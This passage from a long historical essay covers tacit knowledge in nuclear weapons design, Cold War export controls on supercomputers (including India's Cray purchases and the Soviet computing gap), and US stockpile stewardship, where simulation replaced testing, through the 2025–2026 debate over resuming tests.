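MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that disarmament could partly uninvent nuclear weapons, which people often say is impossible. The physics would survive in textbooks, but skills disappear when the people who have them die without training successors. If all states stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, a later government could not start production from archived drawings alone. It would have to reinvent part of the technology, and inspectors might notice the effort before it succeeded.

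MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that "uninvented" nuclear weapons could be built again. They gave three reasons why the knowledge would be easier to recover than it had been to discover: everyone would know that the task was possible, engineers could bring relevant skills from other work, above all from nuclear power, and a state might be content with a crude weapon. They compared tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down, and argued that governments would still need to control fissile material and persuade states that they were safer without the weapons.

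Later writers have mostly supported the idea that a lack of tacit knowledge hinders weapons programmes. Dennis argued in 2013 that a programme without it would probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that this would not stop a determined state. Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, considered states that give up their weapons but count on being able to rebuild them. He warned that weapons design could be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence, in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle?* *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Ford and Ritchie both apply the argument to policy, but neither adds a new case to test it.

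*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) adds new evidence on where new weapons programmes found their experts. There was no mass exodus of Soviet weapons scientists to aspiring nuclear states after the Soviet Union collapsed, though Western governments had feared one. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work and relied on their own scientists, many of whom had trained abroad. South Africa sent students to Europe and the United States in the early 1960s, and five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Most of what they learned there concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

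This supports the view that people matter more than documents. It also suggests that the barrier is lower than the American designers implied, since South Africa's scientists gained much of the skill they needed from civilian work and apparently worked out the rest at home.

### Objections

The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that their skills survive only through practice is a good argument for continuing to test. MacKenzie and Spinardi checked for this bias and found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted the role of tacit knowledge. They also found that the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes, did not claim that the codes were sufficient. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence against bias.

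It does less to answer the objection about crude weapons. Nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on compact, efficient weapons, in which small errors could ruin the result. A bigger, simpler weapon tolerates more error. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued since the 1970s that a small group with stolen fissile material could make a crude but workable bomb with ordinary equipment. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not refute him, because every well-documented programme had treated its first bomb as a step towards a larger arsenal and designed it with matching care. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the work, granted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and that South Africa had to some extent done so. Their findings are therefore a much better guide to states that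 want reliable arsenals than to anyone who would accept a single crude bomb.

The need for tacit knowledge can also decline over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Each laboratory at first depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Much of the equipment that the early weapons programmes had to invent is also now an ordinary industrial product, and AI systems that explain and troubleshoot may replace some of what people once learned from colleagues. Even so, Iran had plenty of written information about uranium centrifuges when many of its machines kept destroying themselves. Its engineers lost weeks, by Carrigan's estimate, before they traced the failures to a small lapse in how technicians handled the parts.

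Brian Martin, a social scientist at the University of Wollongong in Australia, objected in a review that MacKenzie and Spinardi had interviewed weapons designers but apparently nobody in the peace movement, which had never accepted that nuclear weapons were here to stay. This is a fair criticism of how they framed the debate, but it does not affect their evidence about design.

### What scarce computing did and did not prevent

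By the time MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Iraq's weapons programme shows that such computers could be of little use on their own. The programme began in the mid-1970s and had ample computing power, software relevant to weapons work, a thorough collection of published research and a great deal of money. Yet when the Gulf War ended in 1991, it had neither enough fissile material for a bomb nor a settled, practical design. International inspectors later examined its failures unusually closely. Some of the delay was due to Israel's bombing of the reactor that Iraq may have meant to use as a source of plutonium. But the programme's general weakness was a shortage of skilled people, which hampered both the production of material and the design.

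By contrast, the Soviet Union and Britain had very little computing but many skilled scientists and engineers, and both built a first weapon without an electronic computer. Few other cases have good published evidence about computing, so it is unclear how much difference a computer would have made. It might have helped considerably, since a team with only desk calculators, and none of the punched-card machines that had sped up the work at Los Alamos, would have had to wait for answers or examine fewer designs. In Britain, faster answers might not have brought the test forward by much, because in the final year the team was also struggling with manufacture, assembly and the supply of plutonium.

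Scarce computing may have held these states back more once they moved on to better weapons, and their governments acted as if it did. Gerovitch reports that when the Soviet Union acquired computers, work on nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defence left little computing capacity for civilian work. Britain and France bought their Stretch computers only after they had tested their first bombs.

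## Export controls on computers during the Cold War

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union could not freely buy computers from the countries that made the best ones. The United States and its allies agreed on what to withhold through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in Paris in 1949. By the end it had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. But in the early years the United States had strong leverage over them because a 1951 law threatened to end American economic aid to any country that would not cooperate, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*.

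### Lists and exceptions

CoCom kept one list of weapons, another of nuclear items, and an Industrial List of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each government enforced the lists through its own licensing. A member that wanted to sell a listed product to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto the sale (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). The United States also restricted many products on its own, especially those that few others could supply.

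CoCom began controlling computers in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), a study based on the archives of several member governments. In 1968 the American delegation told the committee that computers could improve the yield of nuclear warheads and the accuracy of missiles, and that China should get none. (China had already tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967.) Japan and Britain, whose computer industries wanted customers, disagreed. The British delegate proposed easing the rules for computers with civilian uses, such as prospecting and taking a census, but the American delegate objected. In 1969 CoCom adopted stricter licensing for China than for the Soviet Union on 42 items, hoping to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. By March 1975 it had dropped the stricter licensing for every item except computers.

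The embargo on computers always had exceptions. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States kept Britain in the embargo by letting it sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones. In the mid-1970s the American company Control Data sold several large machines to the Soviet oil and gas industry, and the US government approved others for Soviet air traffic control and for a truck factory on the Kama River. After Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in 1979, partly with trucks from that factory, CoCom's members agreed to stop proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union.

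### The 1984 arrangement with Japan

Until the early 1980s, the United States was the only source of supercomputers. Once Japanese companies began making them, buyers whom the United States refused could go to Japan. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US government, recounts that the two governments therefore agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. At first they kept a list of the ten or so most powerful models and applied the controls to any new computer that could exceed 100 million FLOP per second. The US Commerce Department published no rules and settled the terms of each sale informally with the manufacturer. American companies complained that its decisions seemed arbitrary and that Japan was less strict with its own manufacturers. In 1991 the governments replaced the list of models with a speed threshold.

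A buyer in a country that Washington did not fully trust could still get a supercomputer if it accepted safeguards. *High-Performance Computing*, a paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, describes the strictest safeguards. Operators kept citizens of restricted countries away from the machine, controlled the passwords, ran only approved programs and connected it to no network or remote terminal. They also inspected the usage logs every day and recorded how each program behaved. Some plans required surveillance around the clock. Manufacturers also relied on their service engineers, who visited the site and could notice if someone had changed the machine or was using it for another purpose.

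Inspectors could learn from the logs who ran a program, for how long and how much of the machine it used, but not what problem it was solving. They therefore had to know the approved programs well enough to recognise a different one, which was hard to do while the machine was running.

### Why supercomputers were easy to control

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argue that controls on fast computers make sense only if three things are true: some important military problems need such machines, the countries targeted have the skills to use them, and governments can keep those countries from getting them. They think there is a strong case that all three held during the Cold War. On the third, they found few instances of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer.

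Galeev and Sastry give a less favourable account of enforcement, citing a list of smuggled computers and a much-publicised diversion of a VAX in 1983. But a VAX was a mid-sized computer that businesses and universities bought in large numbers, so smugglers could get machines like it much more easily than a Cray.

Johnston judges that control of supercomputers worked until the mid to late 1980s. The machines were large, and many needed special cooling and power supplies. Manufacturers made few of them, sold them directly to users and had to help run them for years afterwards. A thief would have had trouble moving a Cray supercomputer, hiding it and keeping it working. Even in the early 1990s, Cray Research had only a little over 300 of its main models in use. Companies told Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that they would start to lose track of a product somewhere between about 200 and several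 thousand units.

The small number of makers was the first of these advantages to weaken, when Japan entered the market. Diplomacy could largely solve that problem, but it could not stop the spread of small, cheap computers. Factories around the world were producing personal computers by the million, and in January 1985 the US government gave up trying to control the first of them. A personal computer could not replace a supercomputer, but by the late 1980s engineers could reach supercomputer speeds by linking many ordinary microprocessors. One popular choice was the transputer, a British chip with built-in connections to neighbouring chips. Its makers eventually produced more than a million, and tens or hundreds could fit in a suitcase.

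Dependence on the manufacturer lasted longer because someone still had to write the software that made hundreds of chips work together. Goodman, Levin and colleagues wrote that without this software "the hardware is all but useless". Intel spent hundreds of person-years on such software for its own parallel computers.

### India's two Crays

India was not a CoCom target, but it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the mid-1980s it asked to buy a two-processor Cray X-MP to forecast the monsoon. The United States offered a less powerful machine. An Indian official told Reuters that if this was true, the Americans had "not been sensitive to Indian concerns". India gave in just before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited Washington in October 1987, and agreed to buy a single-processor model in a $20 million deal, according to the Los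 Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The two governments signed a second agreement setting guidelines for later sales.

*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the weather centre in New Delhi kept its Cray under direct American security until 1994. The safeguards seem to have worked at least once. In 1992 the Times of India complained that scientists had been refused use of the machine for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles.

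India also wanted a Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Officials in Washington disagreed about whether to sell supercomputers to countries with secret weapons programmes. An article in The Washington Post (1990) accused a small group in the administration of George H. W. Bush of trying to reverse the Reagan administration's policy by exporting supercomputers to India, Israel and Brazil. Cray built the Bangalore machine in about 1990. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reports that the administration argued over safeguards for two years without reaching a decision, and that India withdrew in December 1992. By March 1993 the $10 million computer was still in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where engineers were using it to test spare parts because nobody else wanted an 11-year-old design.

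By then India had its own supercomputers. In the late 1980s the government had set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and given it about $10 million, the price of the Cray. Its first machine, the PARAM 8000, appeared in 1991, according to Computer Weekly. A 1992 model combined transputers with Intel processors and had a peak speed of 1.5 billion FLOP per second. Auerbach reports that the latest PARAM cost $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered.

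### A competitor or a delay?

Cray's head of international trade affairs, Lisa Kjaer, told Auerbach that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers. PARAM had 14 buyers by early 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. But the competition was small. C-DAC had sold about 30 machines by 1996, only a handful of them abroad. At $350,000 each, they would have brought in about $10.5 million, roughly the price of the one Cray. The delays were also not India's only reason for building computers. Indian researchers had built a four-processor machine in 1986, and the high price of foreign supercomputers gave them another reason to continue.

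The more serious complaint is that refusing India a Cray weakened security, because a Cray in Bangalore would have come with guards and logs, whereas India could use its own PARAM for anything. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (India's main nuclear research centre) and a defence laboratory also built their own supercomputers because the United States would not let them use a Cray for nuclear or space research.

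Supporters of the controls saw the same events as a success. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that pressed for tighter controls, said that India's need to develop its own machine "vindicates our policy". Johnston reports the fuller argument that the refusal delayed India's covert weapons work by four years, and that American companies lost nothing to foreign rivals because India could not buy an equivalent machine elsewhere.

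The four-year figure is uncertain. Johnston dates Cray's licence request to 1990 and the collapse of the deal to 1993, which is three years at most, and Auerbach describes a two-year dispute. Martin and Raghuram, writing in October 1996, put the refusal seven years earlier, in about 1989. Counting from India's first requests to its first useful machines can give four years, but those dates are uncertain too.

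There probably was some delay in computing, and it may have lasted longer than PARAM's speed suggests. C-DAC adapted the weather centre's forecasting program for PARAM, but an engineer who had worked on it and later joined Cray's parent company said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. C-DAC's director replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met its targets. Both men had a commercial interest, so the Bhabha centre's plans are better evidence. In 1996 the head of its computer division said that the centre wanted to buy a Cray, despite having built its own supercomputer, because it would have to modify its own machines for some high-speed work. American policy had loosened by then. The American company Digital shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute that year, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

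But the delay in computing may not have delayed a weapon. Historians would need the Bhabha centre's records from about 1987 to 1993 to find out which weapons calculations its staff postponed or simplified, and whether that made a warhead late. India's testing history gives some reason to doubt that it did. India prepared to test in 1995, held back under American pressure and tested in 1998, so politics affected the timing at least as much as computing did. The claim about competition needs different evidence, mainly government papers showing whether India would have paid for PARAM if the second Cray had arrived on time.

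### The effect on Soviet computing

Soviet computers remained far behind American ones throughout the period. The Elbrus-2, the most powerful Soviet machine to go into series production, appeared in the mid-1980s with a peak of 94 million FLOP per second. The Cray-1 had reached 160 million in 1976.

The embargo cannot have started this lag, because a Moscow institute director had already acknowledged it in 1950, eight years before CoCom controlled computers. Goodman, Levin and colleagues attribute the lag mainly to a cumbersome political and economic system and to factories that could not make good enough components. Around 1990, Soviet industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western manufacturers were making chips with over a million. Soviet policy added to the problem by forbidding computer designers to use Western parts. *Minding the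 Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a thesis on the 1960s, concludes that policies on both sides maintained and widened the gap.

The Soviet Union made up some of the difference by buying and stealing Western machines. In the early 1980s a Soviet double agent gave French intelligence the official list of what to acquire, with a budget in roubles for each item. But Soviet organisations often wasted what they obtained. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Olympic committee might all pursue the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding each other. The embargo made Western computers scarcer and more expensive, and Soviet planning made poor use of them, but it is hard to say how much of the lag was due to each.

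### The effect on Soviet weapons

The embargo might have had little effect on Soviet nuclear weapons, even if it held back Soviet computing a great deal. The Soviet Union tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1955, before CoCom controlled computers and only three years after the United States tested one. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) concluded that the fastest computers had never been essential for designing even fairly sophisticated nuclear weapons. It noted that Soviet and Chinese designers had managed with less computing power than the Americans.

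Ivan Sofronov, the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the first Soviet weapons laboratory, co-wrote the joint paper with Goodman. He and his Russian co-authors believed that better mathematical methods had compensated very successfully for slow machines in high-priority work. They had reputations to defend, and little had appeared in the West that would let anyone check their claim. But the claim is plausible, since a programme with priority access to the country's computers and mathematicians will suffer less than the average Soviet user.

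Soviet designers may have compensated for slow computers by doing more experiments. In 1986 the US Department of Energy said computers had cut the number of tests using conventional explosives from 180 for a 1955 weapon to fewer than five for a current one. The department was arguing for more supercomputers, and experience must have accounted for part of the drop, but a laboratory with less computing would probably still have needed more of these tests. The Soviet Union also conducted 715 nuclear tests between 1949 and 1990.

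Those who credit the embargo with weakening the Soviet military are mostly thinking of non-nuclear weapons. Leese (2023) argues that it put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage just as computerized American weapons were threatening its numerical advantage. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?*, credits export controls in general with a critical role in the West's success. Richard Perle, who led the tightening of controls at the Pentagon in the 1980s, later visited an aircraft plant near Moscow. Perle (2002) recalls that the Russians there freely acknowledged the importance of Western technology, which he took as proof that the controls were right. However, his hosts had a reason to flatter him, because they were looking for Western partners to help sell their aircraft.

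The best-known breach of the embargo also involved conventional forces. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools. Galeev and Sastry report that the tools made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to detect. If so, withholding them would have kept the submarines noisier for longer, because Soviet industry could not make the parts as well without them. Nobody has produced an example of a Soviet nuclear warhead delayed by the lack of a Western computer.

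## Simulation in place of nuclear testing since 1992

The United States carried out its most recent nuclear test in September 1992, nine months after the Soviet Union broke up. A law passed that autumn imposed a nine-month moratorium and prohibited any test after September 1996 unless another country tested first. In 1996 President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans every nuclear explosion, however small.

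The American moratorium now rests mainly on policy. The 1992 law's ban on testing lapsed once other countries had tested, and the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The treaty has never entered into force because 44 specific countries must ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not. But successive presidents chose not to test, so the weapons laboratories had to find another way to know whether their weapons worked.

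### Stockpile stewardship

During the Cold War, the military usually replaced a weapon with a newer, tested one before it reached the end of its design life. Without tests, the United States would have to keep its existing weapons for decades longer than planned. In 1995 the Department of Energy began stockpile stewardship, a 15-year programme to look after them.

The programme has four main parts. Technicians regularly take apart a sample of weapons to look for damage. Experimenters study how the materials age. Designers review the records of old tests, and they use weapons codes to predict whether a crack, a corroded surface or a new part would make a difference. New parts are themselves a problem because many of the original manufacturing processes no longer existed, as the General Accounting Office noted in 1999.

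The task was to keep tested designs reliable. A 1994 policy review also required the department to remain able to design and certify new weapons, but the United States has not added a wholly new warhead design to its stockpile since testing stopped.

The laboratories came to express their confidence as a ratio of margin to uncertainty, as an engineer might for a bridge. If a bridge can carry 60 tonnes and the heaviest lorry weighs 40, the margin is 20 tonnes. If the estimate of the bridge's strength could be wrong by 5 tonnes, the ratio is 4. Rust reduces the margin, and better measurements reduce the uncertainty. A ratio well above 1 is reassuring, but an engineer can calculate a high ratio for a bridge that is close to collapse if they have overlooked a way it could fail.

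### ASCI and its machines

The computing part of stewardship was the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which later became the permanent Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme. Its goal was to simulate a whole weapon in three dimensions, in finer detail and with fewer approximations than older codes. Designers had been able to treat much of a new weapon as symmetrical and calculate only a slice of it, but damage from ageing may not be symmetrical.

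The department worked out the computing speed it needed from a two-dimensional calculation that had taken up to 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP. According to the General Accounting Office, the department reasoned that a three-dimensional version would be 1,000 times larger, and that more complete physics could make it another 100,000 times larger. The department concluded that it needed 100 trillion operations per second to finish its largest calculations within days.

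Those figures do not quite support that conclusion. A computer of that speed would have been roughly 40,000 times faster than a Y-MP, so it could have finished the three-dimensional version in about half a day. With all the extra physics, it would have needed more than a century. The larger factor was presumably an upper limit, and the target was probably based partly on what manufacturers could build in time.

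The deadline was 2004 because the designers with experience of nuclear tests were retiring. The plan was for those who remained to compare the new codes' results with what they knew from real explosions.

In 1995 the department expected ASCI to cost $1.7 billion for the fiscal years 1996 to 2001. By 1999 the estimate was $2.9 billion for those years and $5.2 billion for 1996 to 2004. Computers were a fairly small part of the cost. Of the $516 million requested for 1999, $70 million was for the machines and $152 million for new software. Only $13 million was for verification and validation, although the experimental facilities that supplied much of the validation data had their own budgets.

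The General Accounting Office could not establish whether ASCI was on schedule. The programme had hundreds of milestones, but its managers had not defined how most of them would be met, planning documents gave conflicting lists and dates, and the main plan dated from 1996. Manufacturers had met most of their contract dates for delivering hardware, though some machines had not passed all their acceptance tests. The department did not track the cost of individual projects, so it could not tell which were over budget. The department agreed to improve its planning, but rejected the auditors' recommendations on tracking costs and on putting the programme under the closer oversight it required for "strategic systems". The auditors criticised the programme's management but did not conclude that the science was failing.

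The table lists some of the machines that followed. The speeds and uses in the rows down to Sierra come from a history by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that has run the weapons laboratories since 2000.

| Machine | Laboratory and approximate date | Trillion operations per second | Use or significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia, 1997 | 1 | First computer in the world to reach this speed |
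| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos, 1998 | 3 | Helped develop a process for making replacement plutonium parts |
| ASCI White | Livermore, 2000 | 12 | Ran the first three-dimensional simulation of a complete weapon |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore, 2004 | 360 (after expansion) | Helped assess how plutonium ages |
| Purple | Livermore, 2005 | 100 | Ran a complex three-dimensional weapons code in regular use |
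| Roadrunner | Los Alamos, 2008 | 1,000 | Helped close a long-standing gap in the understanding of weapon physics |
| Sequoia | Livermore, 2012 | 20,000 | Estimated the uncertainty in predictions |
| Trinity | Los Alamos, 2016 | 41,500 | Ran more exact simulations than its predecessor |
| Sierra | Livermore, 2018 | 125,000 (projected) | Gave Livermore about six times Sequoia's speed |
| El Capitan | Livermore, 2024 | 1,809,000 | Supports the development and maintenance of the stockpile |

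Purple reached the target speed about a year late. The programme's real goal was routine simulation in three dimensions. The date it achieved this is less clear, because NNSA credits both Purple and Cielo, a Los Alamos machine from about 2011. The capability probably arrived gradually.

Livermore bought El Capitan under a contract worth about $600 million, and the machine was the world's fastest computer when it entered the rankings in November 2024, at a measured 1.742 exaflops, according to Lockwood's *El Capitan*. (An exaflop is a million trillion operations per second.) The latest figure, in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), is 1.809 exaflops, about 18,000 times the speed ASCI had aimed for. By then El Capitan was second to LineShine, a Chinese machine that reached 2.198 exaflops. The top ten had not changed by November 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

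### What the simulations had to build on

The United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests, which gave it far more data for validating codes than any other country had. A designer who adjusts a code today can check whether it still reproduces the results of old tests, including tests of the same weapon or a similar one. In the 1990s the laboratories could also still consult people who had designed those weapons and knew which parts of a code had needed adjusting.

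The laboratories have added to the archive with new experiments. One facility at Los Alamos takes X-ray pictures of mock weapons that contain no working nuclear charge. Livermore's National Ignition Facility uses lasers to produce fusion in tiny capsules of fuel. The laboratories also conduct subcritical experiments in tunnels in Nevada, using chemical explosives to shock plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. The moratorium and the treaty both allow these experiments, and the United States had conducted 34 by May 2024. The laboratories use supercomputers to compare the results with data from the tests before 1992 (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025).

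Research on ageing plutonium combined simulation with physical samples and data from past nuclear tests. In the 1990s nobody knew how long the plutonium in a weapon would last, and a short life would have forced the United States to rebuild much of its stockpile. The laboratories measured old samples, artificially aged new ones and simulated the effects. In 2006 they estimated that most of the plutonium parts would last at least 100 years, and JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, largely agreed. The laboratories could not have made this estimate without the samples, even with more computing. They could judge how ageing would affect the weapons only because they had tested them when the plutonium was new.

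### Whether simulation can replace tests

The directors of the weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces report on the stockpile every year and have never found a technical need to resume testing. Senator Jack Reed told a hearing in May 2026 that the head of NNSA and the laboratory directors had certified for 25 consecutive years that there was no such need, according to CNDP's *US Senate warns of China's nuclear capabilities hours before Xi Trump summit*. Outside reviewers have mostly agreed. JASON concluded in 2009 that the laboratories could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence, and a National Academies committee reached a similar view in 2012, if the government kept funding the work.

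None of these judgements has been checked by exploding a weapon, because the United States has not tested one since 1992. Other experiments can check only parts of the calculation. Livermore's managers had a financial interest in testing when they defended it in 1987, and their successors, who say that tests are unnecessary, depend on the money for lasers and supercomputers. The evidence has improved since 1987, but people outside the laboratories cannot see most of it.

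The laboratory directors were more cautious at the start. When the Senate debated the test-ban treaty in 1999, Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, said stewardship had an excellent chance of succeeding but was not certain to. John Nuckolls, one of his predecessors and a former weapons designer, warned that confidence would decline without tests.

Some feared that new designers would never acquire the judgement of the old ones. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork among Livermore's designers in the 1980s, described in *Nuclear Rites* (1996) how young scientists staked their reputations on predicting test results. In a 2005 essay, *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, he argued that the field was narrowing as each generation had less opportunity to learn this way. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, interviewed designers for *Simulation and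 Its Discontents* (2009). Some older designers worried that younger colleagues would mistake a convincing picture on a screen for reality and not know a program well enough to doubt it.

The laboratories had anticipated this, and in the 1990s Los Alamos set up a course in which experienced designers taught new ones using the records of past tests. In 2015 a National Academies committee recommended that the laboratories also design and build prototypes that they would never explode. Old tests are useful for training because a student can predict a result before looking it up. But the codes already contain adjustments based on many of those results, so a correct prediction may be only weak evidence that the code is accurate or the student skilled.

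One documented loss of knowledge was in manufacturing. When NNSA needed more of a classified material called Fogbank for an old submarine warhead, it found that it had kept few records of how to make it and that almost everyone who knew the process had left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the problem had delayed the work by at least a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. MacKenzie and Spinardi had predicted this kind of loss, and it happened within about 20 years, though it did not involve a failure of simulation.

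The other fear was overconfidence, and the best public evidence on it comes from the National Ignition Facility. Livermore's codes, among the most sophisticated in the world, had predicted that the facility's lasers could achieve ignition, in which a capsule releases more fusion energy than the lasers deliver to it. The first campaign ended in 2012 far short of that. Livermore succeeded only in December 2022, after ten more years of experiments, changes to the capsules, and corrections to the codes based on measurements. The codes' failure is a strong reason to distrust a simulation of something nobody has yet made work, but a weaker reason to doubt a code's account of a weapon that has already worked in tests. It may also have helped with the problem that worried Gusterson, because it gave designers who had never taken part in a nuclear test the experience of being wrong.

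Specialists can disagree even about a tested weapon. In 2005 the New York Times reported that three former Los Alamos scientists were among critics who thought the W76, the most numerous American submarine warhead, might explode with much less force than intended. The government replied that the weapon was reliable, and later refurbished it. The critics doubted the original design rather than how the warhead had aged, and the archive of past tests had not persuaded them.

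Another worry is that the stockpile will gradually depart from the designs the laboratories tested. Each refurbishment changes some parts, and changes that are harmless individually might be harmful together. JASON looked for such an effect in 2009 and found no evidence that the changes made by then had increased the risk. But NNSA has treated departures from tested designs as a real danger. In 2007 it chose Livermore's proposal for a new warhead over Los Alamos's, largely because Livermore had tested something close to its design. Congress then stopped the project. NNSA is now developing other new warheads, again without planning to test them, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts expect this to lead to demands for explosive tests.

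The case for simulation is strong for the weapons of 1992 and weaker for designs that differ from them. Sceptics have shown that the laboratories could become overconfident without noticing, but not that any weapon in the stockpile would fail.

### Other nuclear states

France relied on simulation more boldly. It carried out its last six tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to gather data for a simulation programme, and then closed its test site. Its atomic energy commission has since introduced two warheads, in 2009 and 2016, and says it guaranteed both by simulation. The warheads were new, but they were based on a deliberately robust design concept that France had tested in its final series. France could also check its codes against about 210 tests.

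Britain conducted only 45 nuclear tests, the last in 1991, but it has had access to American data and experience since 1958. The government says its next warhead, Astraea, will be the first Britain has developed without nuclear testing. Britain and France share an X-ray facility in Burgundy for their experiments.

India's experience shows how much harder it is to rely on simulation with data from only a few tests. After announcing five explosions in May 1998, the government said it had collected enough data to rely on computer simulation. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a senior defence scientist who had helped run the tests, said the hydrogen bomb among them had fallen well short of its expected power and India needed to test again. Other government scientists insisted it had worked. If Santhanam was right, India's simulation codes for hydrogen bombs are based on a single test that fell short.

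Russia and China have published much less about how far they rely on simulation. The US government has accused both of breaking their moratoriums with very small nuclear explosions. If they did, they were supplementing their simulations with data from new nuclear explosions, which the United States, Britain and France no longer collect.

### The call to resume testing

The argument about testing reopened on 29 October 2025, when President Trump said he had directed the Department of War (formerly Defense) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the department does not test nuclear weapons. It was unclear what Trump meant, and some people thought he was referring to missiles. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government was planning "noncritical explosions" to test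 parts of a weapon, according to *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, an article in the American Foreign Service Association's journal.

Administration officials have not argued that simulation is failing. At the hearing in May 2026, Wright said that explosive tests were not needed to assure reliability, but that the president might have "other reasons" for one (Senator Jacky Rosen, *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed*). NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, agreed on the technical point but added that the decision was also political and geopolitical, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. Williams also said that his agency conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year.

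Supporters of testing have mostly given those other reasons. Some thought a test would strengthen the American position in arms control talks. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Trump, did make a technical argument in 2024, writing that the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, replied to this kind of argument in November 2025, writing that both rivals had done fewer tests than the United States and had much poorer computational tools, so they would gain more if everyone resumed testing. Hecker's argument is persuasive if other countries would follow an American test, and President Putin has said that Russia would.

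A quick test would do little to settle the dispute about simulation. NNSA would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a full underground test but only six to ten months for a simple one, according to Exchange Monitor. Even the 36-month policy requires only a weapon from the existing stockpile and limited measuring equipment. Such a test would show whether one weapon exploded roughly as expected, but designers would need much more detailed measurements, and probably several tests, to find out where their codes were wrong.

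During 2026 the debate shifted towards China, which the United States accused of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its old test site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, who campaigns against testing, said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from international and other civilian monitoring stations were inconclusive. In August a State Department official said the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing (Salem, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*, 2026). The following month NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

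Opponents in Congress have tried to prevent a test by law. In a 2026 statement to the House Armed Services Committee, Representative Dina Titus of Nevada promoted a bill that would ban explosive testing and cut off its funding. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems*, some Republican Senate offices considered proposing that the Energy Department prepare for extremely small explosive tests, but the committee that could have taken up the proposal considered no amendments on testing.

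The administration has also pursued diplomacy. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reports that by October it was pressing China to agree to such visits. On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). By early December the United States had not conducted an explosive nuclear test, though Trump had not ruled one out.

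## The dispute over supercomputer thresholds, 1993 to 2006

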